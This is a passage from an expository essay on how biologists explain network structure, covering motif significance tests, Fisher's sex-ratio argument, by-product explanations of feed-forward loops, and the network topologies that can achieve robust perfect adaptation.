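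This happens because swaps preserve the number of arrows at each node, and therefore the number of pairs of arrows that start from the same node. In a network without feedback loops or two-way connections, each of these pairs belongs either to a feed-forward loop or to an open pattern, so one more loop means one fewer open pattern. The same holds for pairs that end at the same node and for pairs that form a chain. Reporting that the loop is over-represented and the three open patterns are under-represented therefore repeats the same finding four times. Ginoza and Mugler did not think this invalidated the feed-forward loop as a motif, and they found no strong correlation between the bi-fan and any other pattern.

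### Modelling several patterns at once

Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, dealt with this dependence by estimating the effects of several patterns together. Their method comes from the study of social networks. It gives every possible network x a probability

Pr(x) = (1/κ) exp(Σ θ(A) z(A, x)),

where z(A, x) measures how often a configuration A occurs in the network, θ(A) is the weight of that configuration, and κ makes the probabilities add up to one. A positive weight means that the configuration is more common than the rest of the model would imply.

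The researcher first chooses the configurations. For *E. coli*, Stivala and Lomi included the number of arrows, nodes with no incoming or no outgoing arrows, hubs, two-step paths, and two-step paths that a third arrow closes into a feed-forward loop. A computer then simulates networks to search for the weights that make the observed network most probable, and estimates a margin of error for each weight. Finally, the researcher simulates new networks from the fitted model and checks whether they resemble the observed one.

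In Stivala and Lomi's model, the weight for closing a two-step path into a feed-forward loop was 2.9 in *E. coli* (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0) and 2.3 in yeast (0.5 to 4.1). These estimates are imprecise, but they stayed positive and significant in every version of the model reported in detail, so hubs and two-step paths alone do not explain the excess of loops. Bi-fans were also far more common in both real networks than in the simulated ones.

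The result was different for three-node feedback loops, which some researchers had called an "anti-motif" because they are so rare in gene networks. *E. coli* has none, but neither did 99 of 100 simulated networks, even though the model had no term to suppress them, so their absence needs no special explanation.

The weight measures how much more likely an arrow is if it would close a path, which is not quite the same as a motif count. Fitting a model with a plain count of triangles usually fails to converge, so Stivala and Lomi used a version in which additional triangles on the same arrow count for less. Even this did not always work, as they could not fit a model with triangles to a map of the male *C. elegans* that has 579 nodes and 5,246 connections.

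### Finding motifs by compression

A regular network has a shorter description than a random one, just as "AB fifty times" is shorter than a list of a hundred letters. Bénichou and colleagues define the motifs of a network G as the set of patterns that gives it the shortest complete description. They measure its length in bits:

L = −log₂ P(G) + L(model).

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the network once the model is known, and the second is the number needed to specify the model itself. Adding a motif therefore helps only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second.

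The computer first lists connected groups of three to five nodes. It then takes a sample of the groups and calculates how many bits it would save by replacing each one with a single "supernode". The new description omits the arrows inside the group, but it must record which pattern the supernode stands for, how the nodes are arranged in it, and where each outside arrow attaches. Identifying one of the 9,576 patterns takes log₂ 9,576, or about 13 bits, once for each pattern used. Recording the arrangement takes another 2.6 bits for every feed-forward loop, because its three nodes have different roles and can be arranged in six ways. The arrangement takes no bits to record if every node in the group connects to every other in both directions.

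The computer replaces the group that shortens the description the most, takes a new sample and repeats this until no groups are left. It then selects the shortest description it found along the way. Bénichou and colleagues run this procedure 100 times with each of four basic models, which differ in whether they keep the number of arrows at each node and the number of two-way connections. They also calculate the best description without motifs, and if that is the shortest overall, they conclude that the network has none. The calculation therefore also selects the null model, though only from these four.

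On random networks matched to part of a fruit fly larva's brain, the compression method produced no false motifs. The conventional test did produce them when its null model differed from the one that had generated the network, even after a Bonferroni correction.

They then applied it to 24 connectomes, maps of the connections between neurons, from four species, and found motifs in 13 of them. In the whole brain of the fly larva, with 2,952 neurons and 110,140 connections, motifs shortened the description by 28,793 bits. The eight maps of the *C. elegans* head ganglia, which span birth to adulthood, had no motifs, although larger maps of the same worm did. The most frequent motifs were groups of three or five neurons in which every neuron connects to every other, and each appeared in roughly half of the connectomes.

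None of the four basic models includes the neurons' positions, though Bénichou and colleagues call adding them an important extension. Dense groups would also be expected if neurons connect mainly to their neighbours. The method accounts for multiple tests and dependent counts, but Artzy-Randrup and colleagues' objection about distance still applies to its results.

Newer maps allow much larger counts. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* covers two- and three-node motifs, their connection strengths and their neurotransmitters in the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, which has about 130,000 neurons. *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* labels each connection positive or negative, which raises the number of three-node patterns to 710. It compares their counts with those in 1,000 random networks. Signs make the patterns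 more informative about function, because coherent and incoherent loops behave differently. They also increase the number of tests, and at a threshold of 1 percent, about seven of the 710 patterns would pass by chance.

### From a count to a function

Milo and colleagues suggested that feed-forward loops might filter out brief signals in the worm's neurons, as they do in gene networks, because both networks carry information from sensors to the parts that respond. Their count is a good reason to test this idea but is not evidence for it. A significant count rules out only the hypothesis that the network is a random draw from all networks with the chosen features. Distance, growth and selection all remain possible causes, and *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* notes that a non-random structure can be a by-product with no function. A count of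 circuits in trained networks would have the same limit, and would need a null model suited to those networks.

The evidence that the arabinose loop delays its output comes from timing the response of living bacteria, and that evidence would be just as strong if *E. coli* had only one such loop. A pattern can also be important to the cell without being common, and Milo and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss such a pattern.

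## Explaining by optimality and equilibrium, and the by-product objection

Counting the feed-forward loops in *E. coli* does not explain why there are so many. The usual explanation is that natural selection favoured the loops for what they do. To defend this explanation, a biologist has to say why a loop is better than the alternatives and how evolution would have produced it. Biologists have explained other traits this way, most clearly the ratio of males to females.

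### Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio

In many species, males and females reach breeding age in roughly equal numbers. The biologist Ronald Fisher published the best-known explanation in 1930, and Carl Düsing had given a mathematical version in 1884. In *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, the philosopher Elliott Sober sets out the argument over three generations. Suppose a group of parents has 40 sons and 60 daughters, who together have 100 children. Every child has one father and one mother, so the sons average 100/40 = 2.5 children each and the daughters 100/60 = 1.67. Parents who have more sons therefore have more grandchildren. If their descendants inherit the tendency to have sons, sons become more common and the advantage shrinks, until it disappears when the numbers are equal.

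The table gives the expected number of grandchildren for a couple with ten children, depending on the mix of sons and daughters in the population.

| The couple's children | 40 sons, 60 daughters | 50 sons, 50 daughters | 70 sons, 30 daughters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sons | 25.0 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| 5 sons, 5 daughters | 20.8 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| 10 daughters | 16.7 | 20.0 | 33.3 |

The argument uses only averages, so it doesn't matter how matings are divided among males. If one of the 40 sons fathered all 100 children, the average would still be 2.5. Darwin had suggested a similar explanation in 1871, but his version assumed monogamy, and he later withdrew it.

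Fisher's own version concerns what parents spend on each sex. If a son costs c(m) to raise and a daughter c(f), the numbers of males and females settle at

m/f = c(f)/c(m).

If raising a daughter takes one and a half times the parental resources of raising a son, the population settles at 60 sons to 40 daughters. Daughters then average 2.5 children and sons 1.67, so parents get the same number of grandchildren per unit of resources from either sex. The ratio is even only when sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

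### Why the history drops out

Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, used this case to contrast equilibrium explanations with ordinary causal ones. An ordinary causal explanation of today's sex ratio would describe an earlier ratio and the events that led from it to the present one. Fisher's argument doesn't need this history, because a population that starts with 40 percent males and one that starts with 70 percent both end up at 50. A complete historical record would add detail about one population, but it would not explain why so many species with different histories have the same ratio.

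Equilibrium explanations work only for some kinds of equilibrium. Pendergraft's *In Defense of a Causal Requirement on Explanation* reviews the distinctions Sober used. An equilibrium is stable if the population returns to it after a disturbance. If the rarer sex were at a disadvantage, a 50:50 sex ratio would still be an equilibrium, but an unstable one, because any departure from it would grow. A stable equilibrium is global if the population reaches it from any starting point, and local if it does so only from a certain range. The narrower that range, the more the explanation has to include about where the population began. Even Fisher's explanation needs a small exception, because an all-male or all-female population has no next generation.

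An equilibrium need not be an optimum. When a population's sex ratio is 50:50, a couple with ten sons can expect as many grandchildren as a couple with five sons and five daughters. Yet the population could grow faster with fewer males, since one male can fertilize many females.

Other explanations do rely on an optimum. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, uses Geoffrey Parker's study of dung flies, which copulate for 36 minutes on average. A male that continues for longer fertilizes more eggs, but with diminishing returns, and he loses time that he could spend finding another female. Searching and guarding take 156 minutes per female. If g(c) is the number of eggs fertilized in c minutes of copulation, a male does best by maximizing

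g(c)/(156 + c).

The best value on the curve that Parker measured is 41 minutes. Rice points out that this calculation alone does not explain the flies' behaviour. The explanation also needs reasons to expect the flies to reach the optimum, such as that males that fertilize eggs faster leave more descendants, that sons inherit their fathers' timing, and that chance does not outweigh selection.

### Are these causal explanations?

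Sober thought that Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio was not causal, because it does not identify the events that produced the present ratio. Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, replies that Sober was looking for the wrong cause. Skow thinks the cause is that the ratio was never extreme, and that Fisher's argument explains why this was enough to produce the present ratio. The exact ratio in the year 1000 is too specific to be the cause, since almost any other would have led to the same result.

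Potochnik, in *Optimality Modeling and Explanatory Generality*, also considers such explanations causal, but with details deliberately omitted. In her account, researchers may leave out a cause if including it would barely change the probability of the outcome:

Pr(outcome | causes cited) ≈ Pr(outcome | all causes).

Rice calls this the "censored causal" reading, after a term that Orzack and Sober use for models in which selection is the only evolutionary force. The sex ratio model fits this reading well. It includes the advantage of producing the rarer sex and leaves out the genes involved and the earlier ratios. Once we know about the advantage, learning that the population was 40 percent male a thousand generations ago does not change the ratio we should expect today.

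In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik supports the causal reading by considering what would happen if someone intervened, a test she takes from James Woodward and Jaakko Kuorikoski. A cup of coffee left for hours in a room at 70 degrees Fahrenheit will end up at 70 degrees. Changing the room's temperature changes the coffee's final temperature, but changing the coffee's starting temperature does not. By the same test, the resources needed to raise a daughter relative to a son are a cause of the sex ratio, because if a daughter takes one and a half times the resources of a son, the equilibrium moves to 60 sons for every 40 daughters.

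Rice argues that many of these explanations are not causal. In his view, a tradeoff explains the sex ratio. With limited resources, one more son means one fewer daughter. A tradeoff is not an event or a process, and it is hard to see how anyone could change it without changing much else. The models also assume an infinite population, perfect inheritance and constant selection, so they describe a process that never happened. Rice thinks these distortions help because they show that the real details do not matter.

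The causal reading seems better for the sex ratio. Fisher's argument depends on what happens when the ratio is uneven, and without the extra grandchildren nothing would bring the population back. Rice's reading suits the dung fly calculation better, since nothing in it changes over time. But that is because separate assumptions about selection cover how the flies get to 41 minutes, and Rice agrees that those assumptions have to be accurate. On either reading, an optimum explains a trait only if some process brings the trait to that optimum.

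### When an explanation can ignore history

The measure of success has to come from outside the data it is supposed to explain, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can make almost any outcome look optimal. In humans, slightly more boys than girls are born, and *Balancing the Last Birth* (2025) proposes an explanation based on a different measure of fitness, the number of offspring in successful mating pairs. With this measure, the sex ratio among all births can be stable at a value other than 1:1, while the ratio among last-born children settles at 1:1. The proposal may be right, but it needs evidence for the measure besides the sex ratio.

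The explanation must also state the alternatives, because "best" means best among the available options. For the sex ratio, the alternatives are every mix from all sons to all daughters, and for the dung flies they are every possible number of minutes. It is much harder to list the circuits that a cell could have evolved instead of a feed-forward loop.

The process has to reach the proposed state from most starting points. Potochnik cites a result by Eshel and Feldman that evolution tends to reach an optimum or a stable strategy whatever the genetic system, provided that selection stays constant long enough for many mutations to occur and undergo selection.

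The details of the process matter too. Fisher assumed that individuals mate at random in a large population, but some parasitic wasps mate with their nestmates in the host where they hatched. Sober gives an example, based on William Hamilton's work, in which two mothers share each host and have ten offspring each, and every daughter then has ten of her own. "Even" mothers have five sons and five daughters, and "biased" mothers have one son and nine daughters. Counting grandchildren through both sons and daughters, a mother's total depends on her partner:

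| Mother | Sharing with an even mother | Sharing with a biased mother |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 | 167 |
| Biased | 113 | 180 |

In either situation, a mother who produces more daughters than sons does better than one who produces equal numbers, so the population becomes mostly female. Fisher's reasoning is correct, but it does not apply to these wasps.

Finally, there must be no other stable state that the process could equally well have reached. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable, since nobody gains by switching alone. The benefit of a shared rule explains why Britain has one, but we need history to explain why Britain drives on the left. Many biological traits may be like this, because a population that has reached one good solution can be unable to reach another without passing through worse ones.

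### Testing whether selection is enough

Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, proposed a test of whether selection alone accounts for a trait. They distinguish three claims: that selection played some role, that it was an important cause, and that it is a sufficient explanation and the trait is the best one locally available. Selection can play some role without being an important cause. For example, if a gene variant has an advantage s in a population of effective size N, chance dominates when 2Ns is much less than 1. If N is 10,000 and s is one in a million, 2Ns is 0.02.

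The test compares the data with the numerical predictions of a model in which selection is the only evolutionary force. If they match within sampling error, adding chance, mutation or genetic constraints could not improve the predictions much. Predicting the right direction is not enough, because selection can push a trait towards an optimum that the trait never reaches.

The prediction must also hold for individuals. Suppose a model predicts that each animal will divide its time equally between two behaviours. A population in which half the animals always do one and half always do the other would match the prediction on average, although no individual behaves as predicted.

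Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets with the data for both parts of the test. One concerns female digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviours matched the prediction, and individuals did not differ significantly from one another. The same model failed in Michigan. The other set concerns sex ratios in 12 strains of a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains followed the predicted trends, but the numbers did not match the predictions and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection was important in *Nasonia* but that the behaviour was not shown to be optimal.

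Rice (2012) objects in *Optimality Explanations* that a model can make exactly the right prediction for the wrong reason, so researchers need separate evidence that its assumptions are true. For example, the human sex ratio at the start of reproductive age fits the optimality prediction, and in 1994 Orzack and Sober thought this made it reasonable to accept that the ratio was optimal. But men produce sperm carrying X and Y chromosomes in equal proportions, which would give a similar ratio even if selection had never acted on the sex ratio itself.

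Orzack has since become more cautious. *Does the lack of heritability of human sex ratios require a rethink* (Orzack and Hardy, 2021) responds to a study by Zietsch and colleagues of more than 14 million pairs of Swedish siblings. That study estimated that inherited differences account for about 0.06 percent of the variation in the sex of people's children, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It concluded that Fisher's principle was untenable for humans. Orzack and Hardy reply that the principle requires inherited differences while the ratio is evolving, not after it has reached equilibrium. However, they consider it unresolved whether this kind of selection ever shaped the human ratio, because reaching an equilibrium erases the evidence of how it came about. Fisher's explanation does not depend on that history, which also makes it hard to test.

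### Motifs as by-products

The adaptive explanation of network motifs does not yet meet this standard. If selection favours feed-forward loops, the *E. coli* transcription network should contain more of them than shuffled versions of the network do. At best, the hypothesis predicts this trend but not its size, and other processes could produce the same trend.

The loops could be by-products. Biologists also call these spandrels, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed in 1979 from architecture, where it means the roughly triangular spaces between the arches that support a dome. Artists have decorated these spaces, but they exist because a dome on arches leaves gaps. Solé and Valverde (2006) argued in *Are network motifs the spandrels of cellular complexity?* that motifs could be abundant for a similar reason. Cells sometimes copy a gene by accident, and the copy starts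 with the same connections as the original before mutations change them. A network that grows by copying and rewiring can become rich in certain small patterns even if selection never favours any of them.

Suppose that an activator X switches on its own gene and ten others. An accident duplicates X, and the copy, Y, binds to the same DNA sites. Each protein now activates both regulator genes and all ten targets. If a mutation then destroys the binding site next to the gene for X, neither protein can activate that gene any more. X still activates Y, and both still activate the targets, so one duplication and one mutation have produced ten feed-forward loops.

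Cordero and Hogeweg (2006) tested the idea with simulations in *Feed-forward loop circuits as a side effect of genome evolution*. Their model randomly duplicated, deleted and mutated genes and binding sites, without selecting for any circuit. The resulting networks had more feed-forward loops than expected by chance, and the loops clustered around a few regulators, as they do in yeast. This result directly challenges the inference from abundance to function, because no function explains why the simulated loops were abundant.

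Lynch (2007) argued more broadly in *The evolution of genetic networks by non-adaptive processes*, using population genetics, that mutation, recombination and chance can readily produce many features of gene networks, and that nobody had formally demonstrated an adaptive origin for any such network. In the simplest case, a connection has no effect on fitness, and mutations create it at rate g and destroy it at rate l. The connection will then be present a fraction g/(g + l) of the time, and loops will appear whenever the right three connections coincide. But if connections come and go independently, this explains why there are some loops, not why there are more than in shuffled networks. Cordero and Hogeweg's result bears more directly on that excess.

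Lynch's argument is strongest for species with small populations. In a bacterial population with an effective size (N) of 100 million, a selective advantage (s) of one in ten million gives a 2Ns of 20, so selection could preserve a loop that helps only slightly. This does not show that the loop helps at all, and the galactose experiment did not test whether it does.

The by-product explanation also needs testing because, as Orzack and Sober point out, a story without selection is just as easy to invent as one with it. The signs of the connections provide a test of the duplication example, since X and its copy would at first affect their targets in the same way. Duplicating an activator would give the coherent loop in which all three connections activate, which is the most common type in *E. coli*. Duplicating a repressor would give the loop in which all three repress, which is rare. The second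 most common type has an activator X and a repressor Y, so duplication could produce it only if the copy changed from one to the other. Duplicating a self-regulating gene is therefore unlikely to explain most of the loops, although other routes without selection remain possible.

A loop could also arise by accident and persist because it is useful. Cordero and Hogeweg would then be right about its origin, and selection would still explain why it is there now.

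### Evidence for selection

One argument for selection is that the same circuit has evolved many times. Conant and Wagner (2003), in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*, asked whether the loops in *E. coli* and yeast were copies of a few ancestral ones. If two loops descend from the same loop, their X genes should resemble each other, and so should their Y genes and their Z genes. Conant and Wagner found that most circuits did not match this way and concluded that they had evolved independently. They took this as a sign of good design.

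The result rules out the copying of whole circuits, but not every form of the by-product explanation. The ten loops in the duplication example have unrelated target genes, so they would not count as copies of one another, even though a single accident created them all. Mutations could also produce the same simple circuit repeatedly because it takes few steps to form. Independent origins are good evidence of selection only when we know how often the circuit would arise without selection.

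Dekel and Alon (2005) provided much stronger evidence, but for a simpler trait. In *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, they studied how much of its lactose-digesting proteins *E. coli* should make. They measured the cost by making cells produce the proteins when there was no lactose to digest, and the benefit by supplying lactose. If Z is the amount of protein relative to the normal maximum and L is the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre, the effect on growth is roughly

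0.17 Z L/(L + 0.4) − 0.02 Z/(1 − Z/1.8).

The first term is the gain in growth rate and the second is the loss, which is about 4.5 percent of the growth rate when the cell makes the normal maximum amount of protein. The loss rises faster than the amount of protein, so there is a best protein level for each concentration of lactose. That level is zero below about 0.05 millimoles of lactose per litre, equal to the normal maximum at about 0.6, and about 16 percent above that maximum at 5. Dekel and Alon grew bacteria at different lactose concentrations, and within a few hundred generations the cells evolved to the predicted levels.

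This experiment meets most of the conditions for ignoring history. The measure is growth, Dekel and Alon measured the protein's harms and benefits to growth separately from the outcome, and the alternatives form a continuous range. Production rose in some environments and fell in others, so the bacteria approached the optimum from both sides. But the amount of a protein can change gradually, with each small step an improvement, whereas a feed-forward loop needs three connections and a suitable gate, and a partial loop may be useless.

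In a separate theoretical study, *Environmental selection of the feed-forward loop circuit in gene-regulation networks* (2005), Dekel, Mangan and Alon applied the same cost-benefit approach to the coherent loop. They found that it does better than simple regulation when signals vary widely in length, with both brief ones the cell should ignore and long ones it should act on. Testing this would require measuring how long signals last where the bacteria normally live.

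In *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology when there is intrinsic noise*, Xiong, Lancaster, Siegal and Masel (2019) simulated the evolution of gene networks. Mutations created and destroyed binding sites, including the weak ones that easily arise by chance, and genes responded slowly and somewhat randomly. In the main simulations, selection favoured networks that responded to a lasting signal and ignored brief, misleading ones. The controls had the same kinds of mutation but no selection for this filtering. Working feed-forward loops evolved readily in the main simulations but not in the controls.

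This is a better test than comparing loop counts with those in shuffled networks, because the controls include the mutations that might produce loops by accident. It also partly answers Cordero and Hogeweg. Their simulations produced the wiring, but Xiong and colleagues looked for loops that could perform the function, and those did not appear without selection. The two results are compatible if mutation makes the wiring common but selection is needed to make it functional.

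The simulations also produced an alternative to the feed-forward loop, which Xiong and colleagues call a diamond. In this pattern, X acts on Z through two intermediate genes, one fast and one slow. The diamond has the same wiring as the bi-parallel pattern that Milo and colleagues counted, and it filters brief signals through the difference in speed between its two equally long paths. When the only disturbance was random noise inside the cell, the diamond evolved and the feed-forward loop did not. A cell's need to filter signals therefore does not by itself explain why it has a loop rather than a diamond. The explanation must also include where the misleading signals come from, and simulations cannot determine this for *E. coli* because it depends on the bacterium's environment.

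## Deriving circuit structure from a required function: perfect adaptation

The feed-forward loop and the diamond can both filter out brief signals, but nobody has a complete list of the circuits that can. Researchers have come much closer to a complete list for another function, perfect adaptation. They worked out which structures can perform it, instead of starting with a common structure and looking for its function, as researchers do when they study motifs.

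### How bacteria adapt

People who walk into a bakery notice the smell, but after a few minutes they hardly smell it, although it is as strong as before. Biologists call this adaptation: a system's output changes when its input changes, then moves back towards its earlier level while the new input continues. Adaptation is perfect if the output returns exactly to that level. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) gives examples of adaptation from bacteria, yeast and human immune cells.

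*E. coli* relies on adaptation for chemotaxis, the behaviour it uses to find food. The bacterium swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises, the bacterium tumbles less often and so keeps going the same way for longer. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate returns to its previous level, however high the new concentration is. This lets the bacterium respond to a further rise.

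Receptors in the cell membrane control an enzyme called CheA, whose activity makes the cell tumble. Attractant molecules that bind to the receptors lower this activity. The cell can raise it again by attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors. In a model that Barkai and Leibler published in 1997, one enzyme adds tags at a constant rate r, and another removes them only from active receptors, so the rate of removal is proportional to the activity. If M is the number of tags and A is the activity, then

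dM/dt = r − bA.

The number of tags stops changing only when A = r/b. The attractant concentration does not appear in this equation, so the activity has to return to the same level at any concentration.

Doubling the amount of the enzyme that adds tags would double r and the level at which the activity settles, but the activity would still return exactly to that new level after each change in attractant. Biologists call this adaptation robust because its precision does not depend on finely tuned quantities. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) cites experimental evidence that adaptation in real bacteria stays precise despite large changes in the levels of the proteins involved.

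### Integral feedback

Yi and colleagues showed that the Barkai-Leibler model contains integral feedback, a standard method in engineering. Let y be the output, y0 the level to which it should return (the set point), and z a control variable that acts back on the output. The method requires that

dz/dt = k(y − y0).

At a steady state, dz/dt = 0. Since k is not zero, y must equal y0, whatever the input. The name comes from solving the equation for z:

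z(t) = z(0) + k ∫(y − y0) dt.

The control variable z is a running total of past errors, and it keeps changing until the error is zero. In chemotaxis, z corresponds to the number of methyl groups, and k = −b because these groups raise the output.

Suppose the output is the input minus the control variable, y = u − z, with a set point of 10 and k = 0.1 per minute. At first u = 15, z = 5 and y = 10. The input then jumps to 21 and stays there. The error starts at 6 and shrinks as 6e^(−0.1t).

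| Minutes after the jump | Output y | Control variable z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| 40 | 10.1 | 10.9 |

Doubling k makes the output return twice as fast, but to the same level. Ordinary feedback, which depends only on the present error, cannot fully restore the output. If z = 5 + 2(y − 10), the output settles at 12. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 5 lowers it to 11, but no finite coefficient lowers it to 10, because z stays above 5 only while some error remains.

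Integral feedback achieves perfect adaptation only if the control variable pushes the output back towards the set point and has enough range to bring it there. If the control variable pushed the other way, with y = u + z, the output would still have a steady state at 10, but any error would grow. If z is a concentration, it cannot be negative. When the input falls to 8, z would have to be −2 to bring the output to 10, so the output stays at 8. *Local imperfect feedback control in non-equilibrium biophysical systems enabled by thermodynamic constraints* (2025) describes a network that has this kind of limit and adapts perfectly only to disturbances within a certain range.

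Leaks are a more common problem, since growing cells dilute their proteins. If z also decays by 1 percent per minute, the equation becomes dz/dt = 0.1(y − 10) − 0.01z. The output then settles at about 10.5 before the jump and 11 after it, so adaptation is good but not perfect.

### Searching every three-enzyme circuit

Integral feedback is one way to adapt. *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation* (Ma, Trusina and colleagues, 2009) searched three-enzyme circuits for all the others. Enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can regulate either of them. There are nine possible connections, including one from each enzyme to itself, and each can activate, inhibit or be absent, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 wirings. In 3,645, no path leads from the input to the output, which leaves 16,038.

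Because a wiring does not determine how strong its connections are, the team tried 10,000 sets of rate constants for each one, about 160 million circuits in total. They raised the input by 20 percent, from 0.5 to 0.6, and calculated two scores from the output's initial level O₁, its peak and its final level O₂:

sensitivity = (|peak − O₁|/O₁) / 0.2

precision = 0.2 / (|O₂ − O₁|/O₁).

A circuit passed if its sensitivity was above 1 and its precision above 10, meaning that its output had to move by more than 20 percent and then settle within 2 percent of where it started. Only about 0.01 percent of the circuits passed. A wiring counted as robust if more than 10 of its 10,000 versions passed, and 395 wirings, or 2.5 percent, met this standard.

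All 395 belong to one of two families. In 166 of them, a negative feedback loop runs through B, which acts as a buffer. The other 229 contain an incoherent feed-forward loop in which B's activity is proportional to A's. A negative feedback loop alone is not enough, since 11,070 of the wirings contain one and fewer than 400 of these adapt robustly. In the simplest wirings, for instance, feedback from C to A that does not pass through B fails.

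The feedback family uses integral control. When the enzymes that switch B on and off are saturated, they work at full speed regardless of how much B remains for them to act on. B's rate of change then doesn't depend on its own level and becomes dB/dt = k(C − C0), where C0 is the set point. In some of the more complex circuits, B instead activates itself, so that dB/dt = B(p − qC) and the logarithm of B integrates the error. This version also tolerates dilution at a rate α, which only changes the set point from p/q to (p − α)/q.

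The feed-forward family works by cancellation. In a simplified form,

dB/dt = aA − bB and dC/dt = cA − eBC.

At steady state, B = (a/b)A, so C = cA/(eB) = bc/(ae), and A cancels out. If A doubles, production of C doubles at once and C rises. B then slowly doubles, which removes C twice as fast and returns C to its old level. The galactose loop in *E. coli* also overshoots and comes back down, but it settles at a new level, so it does not adapt perfectly.

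In these simulations the feed-forward circuits consistently outperformed the feedback circuits. Yet in 2009 Ma and colleagues knew of no clear example of a living system that adapts well this way, while chemotaxis matches one of their simplest feedback circuits. They suggest that feed-forward circuits may be harder to build from real enzymes. Many enzymes respond to their regulators in a sharply nonlinear way, which would help the buffer in a feedback circuit saturate but would disrupt the proportionality between A and B that a feed-forward circuit needs. Knowing which circuits can adapt is therefore not enough to predict which will be common.

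### From three enzymes to any number

A search with 10,000 sets of constants could miss a wiring that adapts only in rare conditions. Ma and colleagues therefore also analysed the equations directly. Let s(XY) be the effect of a small rise in X on the rate at which Y changes. After a small change in the input, C returns exactly to its old level only if

s(AB) · s(BC) = s(BB) · s(AC).

The left side describes the indirect route from A through B to C. The right side describes the direct route from A to C, multiplied by B's effect on its own rate of change. For robust adaptation, the two sides must stay equal over a range of inputs and rate constants.

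If both sides are zero, there is no complete route from A through B to C, so the signal must travel directly and s(AC) cannot be zero. Therefore s(BB) = 0, which means that B's level does not affect its own rate of change, as integral control requires. If both sides are nonzero, B's effect on itself must be negative for the circuit to be stable, so the direct route and the route through B have opposite signs and form an incoherent loop.

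Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, extended the argument to any number of parts. Let J be the table of effects of every part on every other part's rate of change, and let M be the same table without the row for the input part and the column for the output part. Perfect adaptation requires

det(M) = 0 and det(J) ≠ 0.

A determinant is a sum of products of the entries in a table. For three parts, det(M) has two products, which are the two sides of the equation above. For ten parts, it can have 362,880. Each product combines a route from the input to the output with any feedback loops and self-effects among parts outside that route. Araujo and Liotta proved that in a robustly adapting network these products fall into groups that each sum to zero, and that only two mechanisms can produce such a group. These are an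 "opposer module", which is a feedback structure with one or more integrating parts, and a "balancer module", which is a set of parallel routes whose effects cancel.

Ma and colleagues' two families are the simplest examples of these modules. Larger networks can contain many modules of both kinds, connected in series or in parallel. A network needs at least five parts to combine an opposer with a balancer, so a search of three-part networks could not have found one that does.

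This result seems to conflict with Yi and colleagues' argument that integral control in some form is necessary for robust perfect adaptation, since a feed-forward circuit need not contain any feedback. Araujo and Liotta (2023), in *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, explain that a change of variables can reveal integral feedback even where the wiring has none. In the feed-forward equations above, define z = (c/a)B − C. The terms in A cancel, which leaves

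dz/dt = eB(C − C0), where C0 = bc/(ae).

So z adds up the error in C, weighted by the amount of B. The necessity claim is correct in this mathematical sense, and Xiao and Doyle's *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks* describes the equivalence of robust perfect adaptation and integral feedback as well known for a large class of nonlinear systems. But z is not a molecule, and the cell may have no physical feedback loop. Araujo and Liotta's two modules are more informative about physical wiring than the single principle.

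### Assumptions and extensions

*Only a topological method can identify all possible network structures* (Araujo and Liotta, 2023) states that the theorem covers networks with one input and one output, disturbances that stay constant once they have occurred, and stable steady states. The restriction to constant disturbances matters because if the input in the numerical example rose steadily by 0.2 per minute, z would have to rise at the same rate. That requires a lasting error of 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the output would settle at 12. Having the right modules is also necessary but not sufficient, since a network that has them can still oscillate.

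The theorem covers only exact adaptation, but a cell may need only a good approximation, which structures excluded by the theorem might provide. For three-enzyme circuits, the restriction to two families also holds for approximate adaptation, since Ma and colleagues accepted errors of up to 2 percent and still found only those two. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* repeats the search with circuits of genes instead of enzymes, using the same 16,038 wirings and a tenfold change in the input, and again finds a feedback class and a feed-forward class.

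*The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2025) proves that robust adaptation is impossible in a closed chemical system, one that exchanges nothing with its environment and in which every reaction balances its reverse at equilibrium. A network with the right wiring therefore also needs a supply of chemicals from outside. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* describes a different search method, which favours simple networks. The method recovered 31 adapting three-part networks, all within the two families. This is a useful check on the earlier search, though a method that favours simple networks was unlikely to find a complex exception.

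### Why this is stronger than counting motifs

Unlike a motif count, the adaptation theorem needs no null model. It would apply even to a cell with a single adapting circuit. One stable network that adapted robustly without either module would refute it. Biologists can also use the theorem to check a cell's wiring map. If the cell adapts robustly but the map contains neither module, the map is incomplete or one of the theorem's assumptions is false.

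This is a task-demand explanation of the circuit's structure. Within the theorem's scope, every circuit that achieves perfect adaptation falls within the two classes, so the explanation does not have to show that they are better than alternatives, as an optimality explanation would. Lower bounds on the size of a one-layer transformer that can perform induction are similar results.

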